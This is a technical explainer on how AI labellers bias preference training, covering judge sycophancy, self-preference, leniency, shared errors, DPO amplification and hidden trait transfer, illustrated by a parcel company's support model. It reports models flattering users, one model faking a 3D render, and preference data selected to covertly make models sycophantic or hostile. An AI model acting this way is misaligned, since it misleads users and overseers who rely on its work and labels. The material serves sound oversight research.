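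Human annotators have also favoured wordy text or options in certain positions, according to research cited by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for such biases in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. Length, toxicity and whether the response was a refusal each had only a weak effect alone, but their combinations mattered. Reward models given only the text scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding those three features and a measure of how closely the response matched the prompt raised the best score to 0.84.

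So a fair test compares GPT-3.5's choices with people's choices on the same 200 pairs. If the support staff, forced to choose, also pick the longer reply 60% of the time, GPT-3.5's rate is five points higher, and with samples this small that difference could be chance. The company may still object to the preference for longer replies, but the objection would then apply to its staff's choices as well as the labeller's.

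### Confident and agreeable tone

A labeller that can't check a claim has to judge it by how it sounds. Frankel and colleagues list sycophancy (the tendency to favour agreement and flattery) and a preference for wordiness among the known biases of language-model judges. Training on human feedback is a likely source of the sycophancy.

The parcel company most needs to know whether the labelling model prefers a polite but wrong reply to a plain but correct one. Testing only that pair would show how often this happens but not why. A better test uses four replies of equal length for each email, combining a warm or plain tone with a right or wrong date, and includes the tracking record in the prompt.

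| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and right against plain and right | The pull of warmth | Warm wins 80% |
| Warm and right against warm and wrong | Whether the labeller checks the date | Right wins 90% |
| Plain and right against warm and wrong | Which of the two matters more | Plain wins 69%, if the effects simply combine |

The last figure comes from the first two. The labeller favours warmth by 4 to 1 and accuracy by 9 to 1, so when the two conflict it should favour accuracy by 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. A labeller that catches a wrong date nine times in ten when tone is equal would still mark nearly a third of the false promises as better. If the measured figure is well below 69%, the effects don't simply combine, and the warm tone may be stopping the labeller from checking the date.

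A bias towards confident replies needs a different test, because a confident reply is sometimes the right one. The labeller chooses between "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday" and "Your parcel should arrive on Thursday" twice, once with a record that confirms Thursday and once with a record that only estimates it. It should choose "will" the first time and "should" the second. If it chooses "will" both times, it is rewarding certainty regardless of the record.

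To test for agreeableness, the company can keep the replies the same and change the customer's email. One version of the email says "My parcel hasn't arrived" and the other says "You have obviously lost my parcel". The two replies are "I'm so sorry that we lost it" and "It's at the Leeds depot, due on Thursday". The tracking record shows the parcel at the depot in both cases, so the first reply is always false. If the labeller prefers that reply 10% of the time with the first email and 35% with the second, the customer's opinion is influencing its labels. Chi and colleagues found that current models were good at spotting this kind of endorsement when asked about it directly, so the company could ask the labeller about it separately instead of relying on the overall verdict.

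### Self-preference and familiar text

Models often choose their own answers over other models'. Because a strong model's answers often are better, this preference is a bias only if it is stronger than their quality justifies.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a weaker model's on 100 questions whose correct answers are known. Its own answer is better on 70 of them, but it votes for itself 78 times, so its net bias is eight points. Measuring from an even split would overstate the bias as 28 points. If the judge voted for itself on 66 of the 70 questions where its answer was better and on 12 of the other 30, the eight points are the 12 votes it wrongly gave itself minus the four it wrongly gave the weaker model.

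*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to test whether models were right to prefer their own responses. Stronger models favoured their own responses more, and much of that preference was correct. When their own answer was wrong, however, they were more likely than weaker models to still prefer it. Open-ended replies have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used "gold" judgments of quality instead and measured how far a judge's score for its own response exceeded them.

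Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a gap in both designs. The 30 questions in the example are ones that the judge itself got wrong, so it is probably bad at judging them too. It may vote for its own wrong answer 40% of the time because it is close to guessing, and it might do the same for anyone's. Their remedy is to swap in a wrong answer from another model and compare:

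$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\,\big]$$

Here $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for the first of the two answers, $o_J$ is the judge's own inferior answer to question $x$, $o_K$ is another model's equally inferior answer, and $o_R$ is the better answer that each is compared with. If the judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 34% of the time, only the six-point difference counts as self-preference.

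They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models (including GPT-3.5 Turbo) and nine datasets. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Results from half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

What remained was not evenly spread. These are their results for one family of judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests:

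| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was guessing, and random errors can look like self-preference. The largest made far fewer mistakes in its own favour, but more than half of them were specific to its own text. This pattern comes from one family of 2024 models and one dataset, though a newer study is consistent with it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). A company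 therefore can't assume that upgrading its labeller will remove the bias.

The studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a reduction after adding their control. Both could be right, because reasoning may help a judge spot wrong answers from any source. That would lower the self-preference measured without the control, but the judge would still favour its own answers as much as before.

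The newest models still prefer their own output. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. That preference can't be a correct judgment of merit, but it may reflect an inability to recognise good work rather than a bias towards their own. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with another model's equally weak output.

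DeShong and colleagues cite research that traces models' preference for their own text to familiarity, with judges favouring text that resembles what they would have written, whoever wrote it. Goel and colleagues' results fit this. They had nine models mark other models' free-form answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model it marked by the mistakes the two shared on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its small relative Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

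GPT-3.5 may favour its own writing, which can bias the parcel company's labels when a pair sets its reply against a support agent's. If GPT-3.5 wrote both replies, this preference can't favour either one, although it may still lean toward the reply with its most typical phrasing. To test for the bias, the company can give an agent and GPT-3.5 the same facts and word limit, keep the pairs that the manager calls a tie, and count how often GPT-3.5 picks its own reply. A second, unrelated model should judge the same pairs as a control. If GPT-3.5 picks its own reply 68% of the time and the control picks it 60% of the time, most of the preference above 50% isn't peculiar to GPT-3.5. A similar bias toward familiar text, called preference leakage, can later inflate the small model's test scores.

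### Leniency

A lenient labeller gives higher marks than people would. If it adds half a point to every reply, the order within each pair stays the same and preference training is unaffected. Leniency causes problems when developers keep only the replies that reach a fixed mark, as the TeleChat2 team did by requiring 8 out of 10, or when the labeller takes off marks for some faults but not others.

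One cause is that a judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the most accurate model from each of several companies and used its answers as the key for grading the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A strong model that labels a small, weaker model's replies will therefore tend to overrate them.

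A judge may also be unable to check the work it is labelling. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D render that GPT-5.5 had faked. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the project and inspect the geometry, which it can't do dependably if it can't reliably operate the software. The same article cites OpenAI's GDPval, whose automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

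In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that marked work against a written list of criteria gave lower marks than the human raters did, seemingly in part because they rarely awarded the top level. Afrasyab's judges, by contrast, approved more answers than the clinicians did. Noticing an omission is a different task from deciding whether work deserves full marks, so a company can't apply a correction made for one to the other.

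The parcel company should therefore measure GPT-3.5's leniency separately for each fault. It could collect 200 replies that the manager has rejected, 100 that make a false promise and 100 that blame the customer, and ask GPT-3.5 whether each is good enough to send. If GPT-3.5 passes 55 of the first group and 4 of the second, the company needs a separate check on dates. Raising the pass mark won't help much, because good replies would fail before all the false promises did.

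### Languages, dialects and norms of politeness

Standards of politeness differ between languages and countries. Someone writing a reply in German has to choose between the formal *Sie* and the informal *du*, and a Japanese company writes to customers in honorific forms that have no English equivalent. An apology that seems warm in one country can seem insincere in another. A labeller trained mostly on English may apply English standards of politeness to other languages, and may also miss obvious errors in languages that were less common in its training data.

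The measurements above provide little evidence about this, because Goel, Kim, Roytburg and their colleagues tested judges almost entirely on English text. A company that serves several markets has to collect its own evidence and separate three questions.

One way to test whether language affects the labeller's verdicts is to have a professional translate the emails and replies in 200 English pairs into Polish, then count how many verdicts change. The baseline is the share that change when the labeller sees the same English pair twice. If 6% change when the English pairs are repeated and 20% change in Polish, about 14 percentage points come from the language or the translation, and a Polish-speaking agent can check the changed pairs to see which.

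Another test checks whether the labelling model treats customers differently depending on how they write. The tester rewrites the email in Scots, Nigerian English or the hurried style of someone typing in a second language, and keeps the facts and both replies the same. The customer's grammar doesn't affect which reply has the right date, so any label changes above the baseline are a bias, unless the new wording suggests that the customer would find one of the replies harder to follow.

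Translated replies can't show whether the labeller shares the local idea of politeness, because a faithful translation of an English apology still follows English conventions. Local staff have to write or choose the replies themselves. With 100 pairs per language and agreement near 80%, the margin of error is about eight points, which is small enough to find a market where the labels fail badly but too large to rank the markets. Testing many languages also makes false alarms more likely. If the labeller were equally good in ten languages and the company tested each at the usual 5% level, there would still be a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent problem, so the company should repeat a surprising result on new pairs before acting on it.

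### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A vote among several labellers cancels only the mistakes they don't share, and Afrasyab's four judges shared many. Larger studies have found the same pattern.

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

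Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found, in a study of 130 models, that better models made more similar mistakes. They compared each model with others of similar ability from other developers, using a measure that works like Cohen's kappa except that it calculates chance agreement from each model's accuracy.

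Neither study put a number on what this does to a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did, with nine models from seven families. The main task was to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had labels from 100 people. Kohli recorded where each judge departed from the human majority, measured the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the judges' errors, and used a standard formula from survey sampling:

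$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges who would provide as much information. With $k = 9$ and $\bar\phi = 0.39$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

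Results were similar on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known labels. The correlation was 0.44, and the panel was worth two votes. The panel chose correctly on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. At that correlation, three judges are worth 1.6 votes, so the other six add only 0.4.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. On the sentence task, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one judge per family was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. Giving the better judges more weight barely improved accuracy.

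Kohli's comparison with people is less reliable. Kohli simulated ten human annotators by drawing each answer at random from the 100 labels for that item, and found that they were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Real people keep their habits from one item to the next, so the simulation may make them look more independent than they are.

The judges in that study are now one or more generations old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) found a similar pattern. It compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. The paper does not establish the cause. The judges may have absorbed the same assumptions in training, or they may all read the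 criteria more literally than people do. On items where the human raters disagreed, the human label may be the outlier.

Panels can still be useful. DeShong and colleagues cited a study in which several small judges did better than one large one. Kohli sees no contradiction, because that study compared the panel with its average member, not its best. A panel is safer for a company that doesn't know which judge is best, and it reduces the effect of a bias that only one member has, such as a preference for its own text.

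Agreement within a panel is also some evidence that a label is right. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they were split. If the parcel company skipped human review for every unanimous label, about one in eleven of those labels might still be wrong.

The company can use the audit set to choose a panel, because it shows where each candidate disagrees with the manager. It should start with the most accurate judge and add a second only if that judge's errors fall on different pairs, regardless of who developed it. If both judges prefer the reply promising delivery tomorrow, the second does not correct the first's error. The company would do better to spend the money for a third judge on more of the manager's time.

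## How a labeller's bias enters the tuned model

Random label errors mostly cancel out in training, but a labeller's bias doesn't. DPO can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong one in the tuned model.

### Random errors weaken a preference

Suppose the support manager prefers reply A to reply B for 90% of emails of a certain kind, and GPT-3.5 reverses one label in five at random. A label favours A if the manager does and the label survives, or if the manager favours B and GPT-3.5 reverses the label:

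$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

More generally, if $p$ is the true share and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels reversed, the labels favour A with frequency

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, A's lead over an even split shrinks from 40 points to 24, and it takes about six times as many pairs to establish with the same confidence that A is the favourite. A stays ahead at any error rate below 50%.

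*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models scored 0.80 on RewardBench when a quarter of their training labels were random, 0.76 when half were and 0.72 when three quarters were. The score fell to 0.53, close to guessing, only when every label was random. A random label is still right about half the time, so when half the labels were random, only about a quarter were reversed.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 human-labelled pairs and had it label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, its labels matched the human ones only 57% to 62% of the time. Human annotators agree with one another on about 63% of that dataset, so some of the mismatch is noise in the human labels. Models trained on the classifier's labels still did better than models trained directly on the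 500 human labels.

If the error rate is known, training can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version of the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The second term subtracts what the reversed labels contribute on average. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives a correction with the same aim. The formula above assumes that every label is equally likely to be reversed, whatever the two replies contain. This is often untrue of AI labellers. *DeDPO* (2026) compared a vision-language model's labels for generated images with human labels and found systematic differences.

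### How a 55% tilt becomes an 88% habit

Now suppose GPT-3.5 makes no random errors but picks the wordier of two equally good replies 55% of the time. Let $m$ be the margin by which the tuned model's implied reward favours the wordier reply, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two changes in log-probability:

$$m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(\text{wordy}) - \Delta(\text{short})\big]$$

Averaged over many such pairs, the DPO loss is

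$$-0.55 \log \sigma(m) - 0.45 \log \sigma(-m)$$

The loss has slope $\sigma(m) - 0.55$, so it is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.55$. That gives $m = \log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in log-probability has to be 0.2/0.1 = 2, which multiplies the odds of the wordier reply by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that wrote the wordier reply half the time before tuning writes it 88% of the time afterwards (7.4/8.4).

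The implied rewards match the labels exactly, at 55%. The amplification comes from beta. The smaller beta is, the further the probabilities have to move to produce a margin of 0.2. The table shows how often a model that starts out writing the wordier reply 50% of the time would write it at the theoretical optimum.

| Labeller picks the wordier reply | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
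|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 65% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |

An audit can easily miss a slight bias toward longer replies. In a test on 200 equally good pairs, a labeller that favours the longer reply 55% of the time would pick it about 110 times, and an unbiased labeller could easily do the same by chance.

A small $\beta$ amplifies correct preferences too, which is why random errors do less harm. In the first example, the reversed labels cut the labels' odds in favour of A from 9 to 1 to 2.8 to 1. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, those odds still multiply the model's odds of writing A by about 35,000.

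Correcting for random errors makes a systematic bias worse. If the company uses the robust loss and assumes that 20% of labels are random mistakes, the formula adjusts the 55% to (0.55 − 0.2)/0.6, or 58%, as if random errors had weakened a stronger preference. The optimum then rises from 88% to 97%.

The same arithmetic applies to human labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which raters' condition while working shifts a preference from 50% to 53%. At DPO's optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, that 53% would become 77%.

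Training may stop while the margin is still well below its optimum of 0.2. Of every 100 pairs, 55 push the model toward wordiness and 45 push it back, so the net push at the start is a tenth of what it would be if all 100 labels agreed, and it weakens as the margin approaches 0.2. If every pair pushes the same way, the pushes don't balance at any margin, which is how one extra heading per response led to 81 headings in the experiment described earlier.

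### Measuring the amplification

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested both the amplification and a remedy. To get labels with a known bias, they added signatures to 7,177 response pairs from UltraFeedback, using first names that suggested the writer was a woman or a man, and black or white. They simulated 60 annotators, who voted according to GPT-4's quality scores plus a planted preference for certain names. On average, the simulated annotators favoured woman-coded and black-coded names by about 1.0 in log-odds each. The starting model signed with each group of names about equally often.

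After DPO, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave woman-coded names a probability of 0.96 and black-coded names 0.99, and Llama 3.1 8B gave them 0.97 and 0.99.

These shifts are large, but theory predicts larger ones. On pairs that differed only in whether the name was woman-coded, the labels favoured the woman-coded name by 0.95 in log-odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the theoretical optimum would favour it by 9.5 in log-odds, or about 13,000 to 1. The observed probability of 0.96 is about 27 to 1.

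A follow-up test supports the explanation that training ended too soon. Ferrara and colleagues trained the biased Qwen model toward an even split, using the exact correction derived from theory. After 1,000 steps, the probability of a woman-coded name had fallen to 0.74 instead of 0.50. They attribute the shortfall to limited training. When they increased the correction to compensate, the probability averaged 0.50 over three runs.

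Their remedy, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), gives the bias its own place in the formula. Someone first declares an attribute that a program can detect, such as length or a type of name. Annotator $k$ then prefers the first response with probability

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k\big[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\delta(y)$ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias toward it. Training estimates the biases along with the model. When both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the extra term is zero and BA-DPO is the same as DPO for that pair.

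The extra term changes how much each pair counts. The labeller in the earlier length test picks the longer of two equally good replies 65% of the time, a tilt of 0.62. Once training has estimated that tilt, a pair starts with a weight of 0.35 if the longer reply won and 0.65 if the shorter one won. Over 100 pairs, the total push toward longer replies (65 × 0.35) equals the total push toward shorter ones (35 × 0.65), so the labeller's bias creates no net push toward length.

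BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. A reward model scored BA-DPO's answers as highly as DPO's, and the models tuned with BA-DPO stayed closer to the reference model. A single bias value shared by all 60 annotators worked about as well as a separate value for each one.

The person using BA-DPO has to declare every bias. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the shift toward woman-coded names, BA-DPO removed just 28% of that shift, and black-coded names stayed at 0.99.

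The experiments also used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 comparisons. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people chose the longer one 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the Qwen model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and the Llama model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase.

Removing half of the extra tokens may be about right, because a longer answer is sometimes better. To check, the researchers tested how well each tuned model's implied rewards predicted people's votes on new pairs. The DPO-trained Qwen model predicted votes about 13 percentage points more accurately when the responses differed in length than when they didn't, a sign that it had learned the preference for length. BA-DPO cut this gap to two points or less. R-DPO, an older method that penalises length directly, removed 77% to 89% of the extra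 tokens, but its gap became negative, which suggests that its models had learned to favour short answers.

The strength of a bias in the labels doesn't determine how much the model's writing will change. The MultiPref annotators favoured Markdown formatting as strongly as length, but DPO barely changed how often either model used Markdown. One possible reason is that only 26% of the judgements involved a difference in formatting, compared with 59% for length.

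### A bias that every annotator shares

The BA-DPO paper includes a theorem about what anyone can learn from the votes. Suppose two annotators judge pairs of equally good replies that differ only in length. The first favours the longer reply by 0.8 in log-odds and the second by 0.2. All of these explanations fit their votes equally well:

| Real value of length | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias |
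|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

In each row, the value of length plus the annotator's bias is 0.8 for the first annotator and 0.2 for the second. Under the formula, the probability of every vote stays the same if we add any number $c$ to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias.

By the theorem, the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases (0.6 here) if the annotators have enough comparisons in common, but not the average bias. If all the annotators favour longer replies, nobody can tell from the votes whether longer replies are better or the annotators are all biased.

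BA-DPO removed the planted biases anyway because the researchers specified which attributes to count as bias, and so treated any shared preference for them as unrelated to quality. Training started from the reference model with the bias values at zero and updated those values much faster than the model. The bias values therefore accounted for most of the preference, and the model kept using the attributes at near the reference model's rate. If the reference model already overuses an attribute, the tuned model will too unless someone sets a different target.

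The theorem suggests a harder problem for a company with a single AI labeller, though this is an inference, because Ferrara and colleagues tested only simulated and human annotators. With one labeller, there are no differences between annotators to measure, so the company can't determine any of the labeller's bias from the votes. The parcel company could collect a million labels from GPT-3.5 and still not know whether apologetic replies win because customers need the apology or because GPT-3.5 is biased towards apologies.

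Adding more AI labellers would show only how their biases differ, and the earlier evidence on shared mistakes suggests that they share much of their bias. The company could still declare length as an attribute and use the version of BA-DPO with a single bias value. That would keep the small model's replies near their original length, but it would also remove any preference for longer replies that GPT-3.5 had good reason to hold. To separate justified preferences from bias, the company needs labels from someone whose judgement it trusts, such as the support manager.

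### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A strong model can pass on its habits through the text it writes as well as through its choices as a labeller, even when a reader can't see those habits in the text.

Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They remove every output that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

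The effect appears most consistently when the teacher and student share a base model, meaning they had the same trained weights before any tuning. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's number choices very slightly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that, in theory, no other instruction fits those numbers as well as the original. A student with the same weights can therefore predict the numbers better by becoming more like a model that loves cats.

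Models differ in how they connect numbers with a trait such as liking cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this by shifting a model's internal activations in the direction that produces a trait. The shift helped the model predict text written by a copy of itself with that trait, but helped less reliably with another model's text. The effect can also spread to similar traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students came to prefer the teacher's favourite animal, city or colour and also related ones.

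Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adding small matrices to a model instead of changing all its weights. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50% of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 13% when they removed the prompt.

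Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to limits in the students' training. They recovered the teacher's trait from the numbers even when students hadn't picked it up, and some of those students learned it after a change to the training method. A company that trains on such data and sees no effect therefore can't assume the data is clean.

### Hidden traits in preference labels

Researchers have also found subliminal learning through labels alone, with no text from the biased model, but only under narrow conditions. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student wrote several number sequences for each prompt, and the judge, instructed to love a certain animal, picked the chosen and rejected responses. After DPO, the researchers compared the student with one trained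 on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The student trained on the original labels favoured the animal more on 96% of test questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, the last no better than chance.

In that experiment, the researchers calculated how much the instruction changed the probability the judge gave each sequence, and used the sequences with the largest and smallest increases. When they instead had the judge choose between two sequences, as the parcel company does with GPT-3.5, the results were weak and inconsistent. For all three animals, the student trained on reversed labels more often showed the stronger preference.

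*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a judge's scores in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words. The judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to it, and training favoured lists that scored above average. The researchers excluded two of the 48 combinations of model, animal and list type, and 17 of the remaining 46 showed clear transfer. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%.

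Another test compared the results from judges instructed to love being rude with those from judges instructed to love being polite. Llama students showed no transfer. Qwen students' answers moved toward rudeness by at most one percentage point, and in one of the two Qwen tests a separate measure of preference moved the other way. Harshness had a larger effect on one Qwen student, but the choices implied by its answers still moved by less than a percentage point.

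Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, or when it was a larger model from the student's own family. The parcel company's small model doesn't share a base with GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 gives ordinary verdicts. GPT-3.5's labels are therefore unlikely to carry traits in this way, although they can still carry a visible bias toward longer or more apologetic replies.

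### Hidden traits in preference pairs

There is stronger evidence that traits pass through the text of preference pairs, even when the models don't share a base. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the Olmo 3 preference data. About half of it is the written labels described earlier, which rank a large Qwen model's response above a small one's. They took factual questions that the models answered correctly, had the user dispute the answer, and counted how often each model switched to a wrong one.

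| Training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12% |
| DPO on the full preference data | 32% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

Almost nothing in the data resembles this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact. The model doesn't give in to a false claim in any of those 11. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspect examples made little difference, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

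The larger Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the way the pairs were built explains how that could matter. When one model, $C$, writes every chosen response and another, $R$, writes every rejected one, the best way to predict the labels is to work out which model wrote which text. By Bayes' rule, the reward that does this is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

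where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give the response. This reward is high for anything the larger model does more often than the smaller one, whether or not it is an improvement. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of writers. The ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the tuned models' rates.

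Imitating the chosen responses increased how often the model gave in by less than half as much as DPO did. DPO on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged also produced less than half the increase. Those pairs came from many different models, which weakens the influence of any one model's habits, but the judge still tended to choose answers from larger models, which tend to give in more often. In another open model, Tülu 3, the original DPO stage used only judged pairs and slightly lowered the rate of giving in, while retraining on pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

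Hu and colleagues found that real preference data can have the same effect when someone selects it for that purpose. They trained five models on 25,000 pairs selected from an existing 740,000. One selection made all five more sycophantic, and another made them more likely to give harmful or hostile answers. Four of the five had no connection to the model used to select the pairs. The pairs looked unrelated to either trait, so a company that downloads preference data can't rule out such tampering by reading a sample.

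The parcel company's written labels are a milder case. GPT-3.5 writes all three replies, so its general habits mostly cancel when the replies are compared, but any habit that changes when it writes politely does not. If GPT-3.5 is more likely to accept a customer's claim that a parcel is lost when it writes politely, the small model could learn to accept such claims too readily, even if no single reply looks wrong.

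### Less variety, and repeated rounds

The amplification calculation also predicts a loss of variety. If two opening sentences are equally good and GPT-3.5 picks one of them 55% of the time, the optimal model under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ uses that sentence in 88% of replies. Common sampling settings reduce variety further because they favour the most likely words. Ferrara and colleagues' small reference model gave black-coded names a total probability of 0.52 but signed 79% of its answers with a black-coded name.

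Kim and Choi found that a labeller with the same base model as the model being tuned scored text almost exactly as that model's own probabilities would. Training on those scores made the model's typical outputs more common and its rare ones rarer. A labeller asked which of two replies is better might not have the same effect, although models do tend to prefer familiar text.

A labeller may also fail to recognise less common tastes. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with varied cultural backgrounds. In an untuned Llama model, the internal activations for chosen and rejected responses differed clearly. Standard preference training removed most of that difference. The researchers conclude that models trained this way are poor judges for groups outside the mainstream, but they measured activations on this dataset and didn't show that a tuned model's replies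 become more uniform.

Training in repeated rounds with the same labeller could in theory compound a bias. If each round started from the previous round's model and reached its optimum, wordiness would rise from 50% to 88% and then to 98%. When Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round with their animal-loving judge, the effect grew if the student imitated the chosen sequences but weakened overall under DPO. Their students wrote only numbers, so it remains unclear whether a second round of GPT-3.5's labels would make the small model's replies even wordier.

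## Correcting the labels with a small set of human labels

The parcel company has 10,000 pairs that only GPT-3.5 has labelled. It also has 500 audited pairs, drawn at random from the same source, that both GPT-3.5 and the support staff have labelled. GPT-3.5 picks the longer reply in 70% of the 10,000 pairs. In the audited pairs, GPT-3.5 picks the longer reply 71% of the time, and the staff pick it 58% of the time.

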